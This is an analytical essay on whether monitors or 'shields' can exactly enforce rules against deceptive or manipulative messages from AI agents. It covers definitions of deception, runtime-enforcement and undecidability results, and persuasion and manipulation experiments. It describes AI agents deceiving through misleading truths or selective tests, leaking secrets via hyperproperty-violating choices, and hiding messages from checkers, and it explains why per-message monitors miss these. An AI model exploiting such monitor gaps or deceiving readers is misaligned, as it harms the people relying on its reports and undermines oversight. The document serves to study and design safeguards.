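A system has *intent* if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Carroll and colleagues discuss a test by Ashton, which requires that the system has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Applying this test usually requires access to the system's goals and its model of the world, which are hard to identify in a language model. Without any intent condition, though, a definition of manipulation could cover a system that produced a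 manipulative message once while trying actions at random.

*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues consider it a likely requirement for manipulation. When she is aware of the influence, they call it persuasion if she agrees to it and coercion if she doesn't. Asking people whether they were aware is an unreliable test, because they may misunderstand the system, and the question may prompt them to say yes.

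The customer in the example knows what the agent is doing. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, cite guilt trips as a classic case in which people can see that someone is manipulating them. The term "coercion" doesn't fit the message well either. By another definition that Carroll and colleagues cite, it leaves a person only one acceptable option, and the customer could still have cancelled.

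A defender of the covertness condition could say that she noticed the attempt but not how strongly guilt would affect her. That is plausible, but it would make almost any emotional appeal partly covert, including graphic warnings about smoking, which Carroll and colleagues don't regard as clearly manipulative. It seems more sensible to treat covertness as a useful proxy that is sometimes wrong, as Franklin and colleagues do.

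*Harm* requires a comparison. By one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it. The customer meets this definition because she would have saved a year's fees. Other cases are harder, because people change even when nobody manipulates them, and many of the changes are good. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, largely because opting out takes effort. Some people consider this a benefit, while others consider it a harm because it bypasses people's judgement. Carroll and colleagues conclude that one can't separate harmful influence from other influence without making value judgements.

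Some researchers would avoid those judgements by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a system that chooses mathematics exercises is meant to change what students believe, and that students can ask for this.

### A judge who is never misinformed

A more permissive rule would allow any influence that leaves the reader with accurate beliefs. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much a sender could still achieve under such a rule.

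A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She considers both mistakes equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. (At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and in this model she convicts.) Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call. The judge knows how the investigation works, and the prosecutor must by law report the full result.

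Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. Out of 100 defendants, on average:

```
                 Result "guilty"    Result "innocent"
30 guilty              30                   0
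70 innocent            30                  40
```

Half of the 60 defendants with a "guilty" result are guilty, so the judge's belief after that result is 50%, and she convicts them all. After an "innocent" result, her belief is zero. Her average belief is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0%, which equals the 30% she started with. Bayes' rule requires this match but places no other restriction on the beliefs a sender can produce in a reader.

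Of every 100 defendants, the judge convicts 60 while knowing that 70 are innocent. She is right 70 times, convicting 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones. She would also have been right 70 times if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation, so the prosecutor has changed 60 verdicts without making her more accurate.

A rule that made the prosecutor disclose every result would change nothing, because he already does. An agent that chooses which tests to run on a software release can influence its readers in a similar way, even if it reports every result. The judge could protect herself by committing in advance to convict only when she is at least 90% sure of guilt. The prosecutor's best investigation would then produce about 33 convictions, about 3 of them wrongful. But this defence depends on her knowing how he designed the investigation, and people who read an agent's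 report seldom know how it chose its tests.

The example also shows a problem with Ward and colleagues' definition of belief. The judge convicts 60 people, as she would if she saw that they were guilty, and she would acquit them if she saw that they were innocent. Under a literal reading of the definition, she therefore believes that each of the 60 is guilty, including the 30 who are innocent. The prosecutor intends the convictions, but by the same definition he doesn't believe the defendants are guilty, because he would choose the same investigation whether he knew a defendant to be guilty or innocent. The 30 wrongful convictions therefore meet all three conditions for deception, even though the judge correctly estimated a 50% chance of guilt.

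T in the war game is also well informed, since 90% of the signallers who defend really are strong. One could accept that both senders are deceivers, but it seems more natural to say that acting on a proposition doesn't always mean believing it, because someone who knowingly takes a fair gamble and loses hasn't made an error about the odds. On that view, a definition of deception has to refer to the reader's degree of belief, which is harder to infer from her actions.

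### What European law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI practices. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by one of Germany's federal regulators. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, divide it into four conditions that must all hold:

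1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. This means that they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
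4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm.

Because an effect is enough, the ban doesn't require the distortion to be intended or covert. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the first proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the final text added manipulative and deceptive ones after amendments from the European Parliament. Under the guidelines, a technique can qualify even if people notice the attempt but can't resist it. A guilt trip could therefore fall under the ban, but only if it caused significant harm, and a year's fees for a fitness app would probably not be enough.

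The guidelines also draw on consumer law, where the EU's Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. But a system that incidentally states falsehoods may fall outside the ban, particularly if its provider warned users and built in safeguards. The Commission wants the ban read narrowly, partly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

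Authorities applying the law therefore need to know little about the sender's mind but a lot about readers and consequences. They don't usually have to establish what a particular reader was thinking, because they can consider how a technique would affect an average member of the targeted group. But the guidelines allow them to consider specific individuals when messages are personalised, which is when an average is least informative.

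Regulators can also collect evidence about a whole system over time, whereas a shield has to decide about one message before anyone reads it. The guidelines describe a well-being chatbot whose advice leads some users to exercise without rest or water, which might give one of them a heart attack. The same encouragement to train harder could be good advice for somebody else. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, thinks it will be hard even for the law to deal with chatbots that worsen a person's mental state over months of seemingly insignificant conversations. In such a case, there may be no single message a shield should have blocked.

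### Five messages

Everyday cases show how far apart these rules are.

Carroll and colleagues give an example of a *misleading truth*, a statement that is true but suggests something false. Someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real, recent plane crashes. If you conclude that your flight is unusually dangerous, and the speaker doesn't think so, then by Ward and colleagues' definition the speaker has deceived you about the danger, though not about whether the crashes happened. Whether a message counts as deceptive therefore depends on which proposition one tests, and a short text can suggest many. If the stories frighten you without changing your estimate of the risk, they haven't given you a false belief, and only a rule about manipulation could apply.

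A poker player who raises with a poor hand, hoping that the others will fold, is deceptive under both Ward and colleagues' definition and the functional one. The bluff in the war game is much the same. Poker players agree to a game that includes bluffing, but neither definition has a condition about consent. A shield that strictly enforced either definition would make an agent bad at poker. It would need an exception for games, and then somebody would have to decide whether saying "I can't go any lower" in a price negotiation counts as a move in a game.

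Suppose an agent tells a woman that her dull speech was wonderful. Most people would call this a white lie, but Ward and colleagues' definition of deception requires the agent to intend to bring about some decision of hers. If the agent only wants her to feel good, the definition doesn't apply, even if she later gives the same speech at a wedding. The functional definition applies if the agent gains from the lie, for example because users give flattering agents higher ratings. Franklin and colleagues propose a definition for the AI Act that requires the aim of distorting someone's understanding, preferences or behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. This would exclude most white lies.

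Suppose that an agent believes a forged notice and emails the accountant that a supplier has changed its bank details. This is an honest mistake under every definition of deception above, because the agent and the accountant share the false belief. A perfect shield against deception would let the email through, and the company would lose its money. A company that mainly wants to prevent such losses needs a rule requiring accuracy, whatever its agent believes.

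Finally, suppose an agent writes, "Fire on the third floor. Leave now by the east stairs." The message is meant to change what people do, and it leaves them little time to think. If there is a fire, it isn't deceptive, and people would be much worse off without it. The same message is deceptive if there is no fire and the sender wants the building empty so that someone can steal the laptops. A filter that looked for urgency, commands or appeals to fear would treat both cases the same.

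### A shield that checks for deception

Sahbane and colleagues have built a shield against deception. It works during training and checks whole policies instead of single actions. It starts from a reference policy that is known to be safe. When the learner finds a policy that gets more reward, the shield computes, for every possible setting of the game, whether S intends to cause T's decision, whether T believes the chosen proposition, whether S believes it, and whether it is true. If S deceives T in any setting, the shield rejects the policy. Otherwise, the new policy becomes the reference.

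In the war game, the shielded agent learned the best honest policy, while an agent trained without protection learned to bluff. The shielded agent also learned the best honest policy in a second game, where T bets on a number that only S can see and S would gain from misreporting it one time in ten. Sahbane and colleagues also tried removing S's ability to influence T during training. In the second game, S then learned nothing useful, because it could only earn something by influencing T.

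Because the check covers every setting, it finds deception exactly when the definition is met. The games are tiny, though, and Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge that exhaustive checking might become infeasible in realistic ones. The larger obstacle is what the shield receives as input: the complete game, T's policy, a safe reference policy and the proposition to test. A shield on an email account has much less:

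| Fact | Rules that need it | Is it in an email shield's view? |
|---|---|---|
| The proposition to test | Both definitions of deception | No. The text is, but somebody has to choose among the things it suggests |
| Whether the proposition is true | Ward and colleagues' definition | Sometimes, if it concerns the agent's own logged work |
| What the reader believes | Both definitions of deception; often the EU ban | No |
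| What the sender believes | Both definitions of deception | No, though a log can show what information reached the agent |
| What the sender intends | Ward and colleagues' definition; the intent axis | No. Testing it requires replays in changed circumstances |
| The sender's alternatives | Ward and colleagues' definition; the intent axis | Partly. The interface limits the possible actions but doesn't identify an honest policy for comparison |
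| What the reader would otherwise do | Ward and colleagues' definition; the harm axis; the EU ban | No |
| Whether the reader sees how the message works on her | The covertness axis | No, though the shield can check for a notice that an AI wrote it |
| Whether the sender benefits | The functional definition; the incentives axis | Only if designers supply the agent's objective and how the reader's response affects it |
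| Harm | The harm axis; the EU ban | Rarely before the message is sent |

Of the rules discussed here, only a ban on all influence requires none of the facts about the reader. A shield could enforce that ban by blocking every message a person might read, including the warning about the fire.

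## Which rules about messages can be enforced exactly?

To enforce a rule *exactly*, a shield must stop every violation and leave every compliant run unchanged. Computer scientists call these requirements soundness and transparency. A shield against deceptive messages could achieve soundness alone by blocking every message, or transparency alone by allowing every message. Computer scientists have studied which rules a mechanism can enforce exactly for more than twenty years, mostly for untrusted programs, and much of what they found applies to an agent's email.

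### Stopping a run

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) characterized exactly which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs. His monitor has no information about what the program will do next, and each time the program attempts an action, the monitor must either accept it immediately or abort the run (Khoury and Hallé, *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, 2018). Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce safety properties and nothing else.

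A limit of twenty emails a day is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it exactly by stopping the agent before it sends the twenty-first. The rule that the agent eventually corrects every mistake it has emailed is not a safety property, and a monitor can't enforce it exactly. Aborting the run after a mistaken email may prevent a correction the agent would have sent later, but if the monitor waits, the correction may never come.

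A monitor that observes only the system's actions can't exactly enforce the rule "No email ever gives its reader a false belief," even though the rule forbids something from ever happening, as a safety property does. Basin et al. (2012), summarizing Schneider's result, point out that the sequence of the system's actions has to be enough to show whether a run complies, and the accountant's beliefs aren't among those actions. Even if she wore a device that reported her beliefs to the monitor, the report would come too late to prevent them. The last event the monitor controls is the sending of the email, so before then it would need an accurate prediction of what she would believe.

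Ligatti and colleagues, whose work Khoury and Hallé describe, studied later monitors that can not only stop a run but also hold back an action and release it later. Ray gives the example of a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. This isn't a safety property, but a monitor can enforce it by holding each payment until the confirmation comes. A company can likewise hold an email until a supervisor approves it, but holding it would be most useful if the monitor could first see how the intended reader reacts. As Ligatti and colleagues note, a monitor can't wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send it.

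### Messages approved one at a time

A shield that approves each action separately can also miss what several actions do together. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026, accepted at IEEE TPS 2026) reports a test of the open-weight model Qwen3-30B on a calendar task in which the user had consented to only limited disclosure. In 22 of 60 runs, the agent's total disclosure exceeded that limit, although each action passed its check. Comparing each action with the declared purpose only reduced this to 20 of 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total eliminated the failures without blocking any of 120 harmless runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

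The running total works because a single trace contains the whole violation and because disclosures can be added up. Misleading impressions are harder to add up. Suppose the agent emails the manager "The new build is ready" in the morning and "Four tests passed" in the afternoon, but the tests were run on the old build. Both sentences are true, but the manager will probably assume the second is about the new build. A shield would have to interpret the two emails together to detect the problem.

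Pandey and colleagues' main result concerns a rule that cannot be enforced by remembering a single run, however completely. A user asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting and lets it share when she is free or busy, but not why. In one run, she is busy with an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, she is busy at the same time with a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both slots are free and both offers are reasonable, but the assistant's choice depended on the secret reason, so somebody who knows its habits could learn about the interview from the offer.

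Pandey and colleagues write the rule as a condition on any two runs t and t′:

```
If    low(t) = low(t′)   and   D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)),
then  α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).
```

Here, low is the declared purpose and any other input that isn't secret, and hi is the sensitive context, such as the full calendar. The function D keeps only the part of that context the agent may use, in this case whether each slot is free. The agent's disclosure is obs, and α keeps the parts of it that matter to the policy, such as the times offered. If two runs differ only in information the agent may not use, those parts of the disclosure must be the same.

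A rule of this kind is a *hyperproperty*, a term that Clarkson and Schneider coined in 2008. A hyperproperty sorts sets of runs into good and bad ones, whereas an ordinary property sorts individual runs. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) places requirements about information flow, knowledge and robustness in this class. The standard example is *noninterference*, which requires that secret inputs have no effect on public outputs. Showing a violation requires two runs with the same public inputs but different public outputs. The scheduling rule is a relaxed form of noninterference that allows public outputs to reveal the free and busy times.

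The impossibility proof starts from the fact that any run on its own satisfies the condition, because it agrees with itself. A monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't flag any run, however sophisticated the monitor is, so it detects no violations.

To illustrate this, Pandey and colleagues asked nine language models to judge ten versions of the scheduling story, three times each. Judging one action at a time, eight models never blocked anything in the leaking runs. Kimi-K2.6 blocked something in 3 of 30 leaking trials and 1 of 30 harmless ones. When the models saw both runs side by side, eight caught the leak all 30 times, and Llama-4-Maverick caught it 17 times. The single-action judges could hardly have done better, since they never saw the difference between the two runs.

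A designer can get around the theorem by tolerating false alarms, auditing the agent afterward by comparing many runs, or comparing runs while the agent is working. A designer can also prevent the leak without detecting anything, by letting the agent write its offer from the free and busy times alone. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties*, Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2022) describe a method for enforcing many such rules when a known number of runs take place in parallel. They prove that enforcement is undecidable in general when runs come one after another with no limit on their number, as they do for an email account, but they also give an algorithm for rules that are safety properties.

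Comparing runs is harder when an agent chooses among free slots at random. Its offers will differ between runs even if it leaks nothing, and no finite number of runs can prove that its choices don't depend on the secret. Someone also has to decide which differences between two messages count. When Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the scheduling task, they first detected what looked like a hidden signal, but the agent had offered the same slots in both conditions and the software had picked up a difference in wording. After they corrected this, they found no leak in 80 runs, which puts the true leak rate below about 3.7% with 95% confidence.

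### Does a rule against deception compare runs?

The definitions of deception suggest that a rule against it is partly a hyperproperty. Deception concerns what a reader knows, and Finkbeiner lists knowledge among the subjects of hyperproperties. This is an inference, not a published result, and none of these papers addresses the question.

If a trace recorded what the manager and the agent believed, that trace alone could show that she believed something false that the agent did not believe. Showing that the email *caused* her belief requires a comparison with a second run, because it depends on what she would have believed without the email.

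Ward and colleagues' definition requires more comparisons. Testing their condition for belief takes three runs: the actual one, one in which the reader sees that the proposition is true, and one in which she sees that it is false. Testing for intention also requires comparing the sender's policy with another it could have chosen. A hyperproperty concerns the runs a system produces under its actual policy, so intention is not a hyperproperty unless we treat the choice of policy as another input.

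A rule of honest reporting also compares runs, but it requires the message to change when a relevant fact changes. This is roughly the opposite of noninterference, which requires the message to stay the same when the secret changes. The release email breaks the honest reporting rule because it reads the same whether or not six tests failed.

For the release email, a rule about single runs, such as requiring every report to include all the test results, can provide most of the protection needed. This requirement also blocks harmless omissions, and Pandey and colleagues' theorem would lead us to expect such false alarms.

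A company can make some of the missing comparisons in practice. It can rerun its agent with different test results and see whether the email changes. It can't rerun the manager, so for her it lacks the parallel runs that Coenen and colleagues rely on.

### Exact enforcement with borrowed answers

Ray's preprint of July 2026 contains an exact result for agents that call tools. His running example is an assistant that sends email and makes payments under three rules:

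- It must never email a text that contains personal information to anyone who isn't on an approved list.
- Its transfers to any one recipient must not exceed a cap in any one day.
- After the user revokes its access, it must send nothing more.

Ray's gate runs a register automaton, which is a finite-state machine that can also store pieces of data and keep counters, such as the amount that each recipient has received today. The automaton can consult a fixed list of yes-or-no answers that something else supplies, including whether a text contains personal information. Ray proves that such a gate can enforce a rule exactly if and only if the rule is a safety property and the automaton, with the help of those answers, can recognize which sequences of actions don't yet contain a violation. (The theorem leaves out rules that forbid every possible run.)

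One direction of the proof constructs a gate that runs the automaton alongside the agent and refuses exactly those actions that would take the automaton into a bad state. For the other direction, if a rule isn't a safety property, then some endless run breaks it even though, after any finite number of steps, the run could still have continued without breaking it. A gate that never disturbs compliant runs has to allow each step, so it allows the whole forbidden run. If a gate does enforce the rule exactly, then the sequences in which it never intervenes are exactly those without a violation, so the gate itself is an automaton that recognizes them.

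The payment cap and the revocation rule depend only on data that the gate can record. The rule about personal information depends on what a message means, and Ray notes that only a fallible judge can determine that. If the judge overlooks a customer's home address, the gate will send the email to a stranger. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees enforcement only if the judge's answers are correct.

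One could write a rule against deception in the same way, with a supplied answer to the question "Is this email deceptive?" If the answers were always right, enforcement would be exact, and the only difficulty would be getting the answers. In Ray's model, though, each answer can depend only on the proposed action and the actions already taken. By the argument from identical views, no function of that record can always be right about whether "Four tests passed" is deceptive, so somebody would first have to add the missing facts to the record.

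Ray also shows that if a rule language allows two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, no program can always determine whether a given set of rules would ever block anything. Engineers can avoid this problem by using simpler rules, such as caps, quotas and revocations.

### A perfectly obedient reader

Rules about the text of a message can also be undecidable. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, study a guard that takes a prompt and a language model's output and either passes or blocks the output. They treat a policy as a fixed set of forbidden strings and assume that the model can produce any finite string. They prove that, under these assumptions, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can determine for every string whether it is forbidden.

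If the policy is decidable, the program that decides it can serve as the guard. Conversely, if an exact guard exists, the policy is decidable, because for any string one can search for a prompt that leads the model to produce it, give the guard both, and read off the verdict. Amer and colleagues show that for an undecidable policy, every guard is wrong about infinitely many strings, and any guard that blocks all the forbidden strings also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

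The technical report by Amer and colleagues is an early version (0.1), dated 5 November 2026, but its main theorem is easy to check because the proof takes less than a page and uses classical ingredients. They say that several of their results are close to known ones.

Whether an email contains a banned phrase is decidable, because a simple machine can check by reading the email once from start to finish. A company could therefore exactly enforce a ban on "we have changed our bank details", but the agent could still convey the same message by writing "please use the account below from Monday".

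The company would rather ban messages that lead the accountant to make a fraudulent payment. Amer and colleagues consider an idealized version of this rule, with a recipient who is *instructable*. For every program, there is a message that gets this recipient to carry out the program exactly, with no limit on time or memory. They prove that no program can sort all messages into those that lead such a recipient to a harmful action and those that don't. The argument goes like this:

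1. Take any program, and write the message "Carry out this program. If it ever finishes, pay €10,000 into this account."
2. The recipient obeys to the letter, so the payment happens if and only if the program finishes.
3. A guard that judged every such message correctly would therefore tell us, for every program, whether it finishes.
4. No such guard can exist, because Turing proved that no program can answer that question in every case.

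Turing's result that the halting problem is undecidable has a short proof by contradiction. Suppose that a program D could always determine whether a program finishes. One could then write a program that runs D on its own code, then runs forever if D's output is "finishes" and stops if the output is "doesn't finish". D would be wrong about this program in either case.

A harmful message of this kind can look safe for a very long time. Another recent preprint, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), uses a program that checks even numbers one by one and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists above 2, and nobody has proved it. An email asking the obedient recipient to run the same search and make a payment if it finds such a number would be harmful only if the conjecture were false.

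The accountant would soon give up on this search. Amer and colleagues write that their result about the obedient recipient "is not a theorem about persuasion", and that it applies to a person only if she would carry out encoded instructions exactly and without limit. They also warn against drawing a conclusion about deception from Rice's theorem, which makes most questions about the behavior of programs undecidable, without first specifying which property and which class of computations "deception" refers to.

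The result also doesn't apply to messages of limited length. If emails can have at most 2,000 characters, there are only finitely many of them, and any finite set is decidable because a program could in principle list all the forbidden ones. But with 100 different characters, there are about 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible emails, and we can know that a correct list exists without knowing how to write it. Amer and colleagues prove that, for an undecidable policy, no program can take a length limit and produce the right guard for it. Deception poses a more basic problem because the policy isn't a fixed set of strings. "Four tests passed" would have to be on the list in situations where it deceives the reader and off it in situations where it doesn't.

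The theorem also does not set a minimum for how often a guard errs in practice. For any probability distribution over outputs and any positive margin, there is a finite set of strings such that the probability of an output outside the set is below that margin. Whatever the policy, a guard can pass the permitted strings in this set and block everything else. It then blocks every forbidden output. It also wrongly blocks infinitely many permitted strings, but the probability that an output is one of them is below the margin.

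A low average error gives little protection against an attacker who chooses the messages. Suppose 1% of uses are attacks, half of the attacks get a forbidden message past the guard, and each success costs at least €100,000. By a bound in Amer and colleagues' report, the expected loss is then at least 0.01 × 0.5 × €100,000 = €500 per use, whatever the guard's average error in ordinary use.

Pérez-Acle's results concern a gatekeeper who reads a program and decides whether it may run. For a rule such as "never open the safe", one can confirm any violation by running the program until it happens, but no checkable set of rules can clear every safe program without also clearing some unsafe ones. Confidentiality, which requires the program to publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it received, is harder to enforce because no checkable set of rules can identify exactly the compliant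 programs or exactly the violating ones. Running the program on both memos doesn't settle whether it complies, since reports that agree so far may still diverge, and one report may be shorter only because the program is slow.

A rule that covers only the first T steps of a program is decidable, but Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must take nearly T steps on some programs. His simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that the hard cases seldom arise by chance and mostly come from adversaries.

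These theorems also show that where a company puts its check affects whether it can enforce a rule exactly. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on a specified action if it sees every action and can stop it. If the violation is the delivery of a string from an undecidable set, no exact monitor exists. They add that exact enforcement is possible again if the violation is instead a later action by the recipient that a monitor observes. The company in the example could therefore monitor the accountant's payments, for example by blocking transfers to unverified accounts.

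### Facts, computation and meaning

A shield may fail to enforce a rule about messages exactly because it lacks information, because the question is undecidable, or because nobody has specified the rule. One way to tell these three reasons apart is to imagine giving the case to an investigator who knows every relevant fact, including what the agent and the reader believed.

The investigator could tell within a minute that the email about the four passed tests was misleading, if given the test log and an honest account of what the manager assumed. The shield has difficulty with that email because it lacks the necessary information.

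She would do no better than anyone else with the message about Goldbach's conjecture. She has all the facts and the rule is clear, but the computation might never end. Pérez-Acle draws the same distinction about his gatekeeper, who knows the rule, can read the program's code and has unlimited time. He calls the remaining obstacle "computational, not informational".

To judge "I can't go any lower" in a price negotiation, the investigator would first have to ask whether the company counts bargaining talk as deception. More facts or computing power wouldn't settle this. The theorems of Ray and of Amer and colleagues don't address it, because both take the rule as given. Pandey and colleagues do discuss it for their scheduling rule, where somebody has to choose D and α, and they acknowledge that this choice can take substantial human judgement in realistic work.

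For ordinary messages, undecidability is the least important of the three. The emails are short, the reader has limited time and patience, and she will either pay or not pay by the end of the month. Whether a particular email will lead her to pay therefore has a definite answer that doesn't depend on whether a computation ever finishes. The shield can't find that answer because it has too little information about her.

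A finite problem can still be far too hard to solve. Amer and colleagues cite work by Ball and colleagues which found that, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, efficient filters may not exist even where exact ones do. An agent could hide instructions in a message so that only someone with the right key could read them. That is a serious concern if the recipient is another program or a conspirator. But a message meant to deceive the accountant has to make sense to her, so the agent can't hide its meaning very deeply. Undecidability becomes relevant again when a message contains code that the recipient will run. Limiting the running time then makes the question decidable, but with the drawback that Pérez-Acle describes.

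Amer and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants to forbid outputs because of their meaning or effect should state what error rate they will tolerate, and for what pattern of use and what adversary. The alternative is a narrower rule that avoids all three obstacles, such as "Every email about a release must begin with a table, copied from the log, of all the tests run on that build." A shield could enforce this rule exactly if all tests go through the monitored interface, because the rule is clear, a program can check it, and the log would contain the necessary facts. The agent could still choose easy tests and write anything under the table.

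## How much do AI-written messages change what people believe and do?

If agents' emails hardly ever changed what anyone did, a company could accept a shield that can't tell which emails are deceptive. Experiments can test whether the emails change what people do. Nobody can observe a message's effect on one particular reader, but researchers can randomly assign people to get either the message or something else. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the average reader effect.

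### Chatbots against debating champions

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four such experiments with 6,923 people from an online survey site. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The partner was either an AI or a human, and participants didn't know which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

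The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, because the best in most groups won prizes of up to £1,000. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. The table gives effects in points on the 100-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

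| Human persuaders | Their effect, against control | The AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The AI moved opinions by about 13 points. Much of its lead over human debaters seems to come from speed. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it (a difference of 0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6). The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted one.

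The fourth experiment measured an action. Participants talked for about ten minutes with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a fundraiser from a firm that had collected money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group (16.6 to 26.0), and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6).

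Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the proposals again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People from the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

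### More claims, fewer of them accurate

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments of this kind, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. They used a language model to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made, and its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

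81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Telling models to use facts and evidence had a persuasive effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be persuasive. Under the facts-and-evidence instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Choosing the reply that a second model predicted would be most persuasive made the open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and 2.2 points less accurate.

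The evidence suggests that the false claims did not cause the persuasion. When the researchers told a model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues think falsehoods may be a by-product of making a great many claims. If so, a shield that removed every false sentence would leave readers better informed but might do little to reduce the change in their opinions.

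Two of these experiments also tested something closer to an email, a 200-word persuasive message that participants read without replying. Conversations with the same models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than the message, a difference of 2.9 and 3.6 points. These figures imply that the message alone moved opinions by about 7 points, roughly 70% of the effect of a whole conversation.

### From opinions to actions

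The accountant's opinion of a supplier matters to her company mainly because it affects what she pays. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, give reasons to doubt that the many studies of opinion can be used to predict actions. They had AI models try to persuade British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, in two experiments with 14,779 people. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a neutral chat, the conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The effect on money was smaller: about 8 pence more per person went to the organization behind the petition.

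The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, neither detectably different from zero. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures.

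These correlations are imprecise because there were so few conditions. The effects on signing in the second experiment also ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which would make any relationship hard to detect. But another result supports the same conclusion. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. A message can evidently get someone to act without changing her mind, and a rule that tests only for false beliefs would miss such a message.

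### Instructions to manipulate

These experiments tested persuasion in general. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested manipulation in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, defining it as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants chose between two investment funds or two food supplements, or took a position on a public policy.

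A third of them read a set of cards that favoured one option. Another third talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option but was told not to deceive or invent information. The rest talked with the same model, but it was told to pursue its goal with manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear and guilt. The table shows the share of people in each group who did what the cards or the model favoured. The last column gives the odds in the third group divided by the odds in the first, so 1 would mean no difference.

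| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal | Told to manipulate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) |
| Staked bonus money on their investment | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.34 (1.13 to 1.58) |
| Donated to a campaign | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) |
| Switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) |
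| Paid for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) |

(The rows about switching include only people who began on the other side.)

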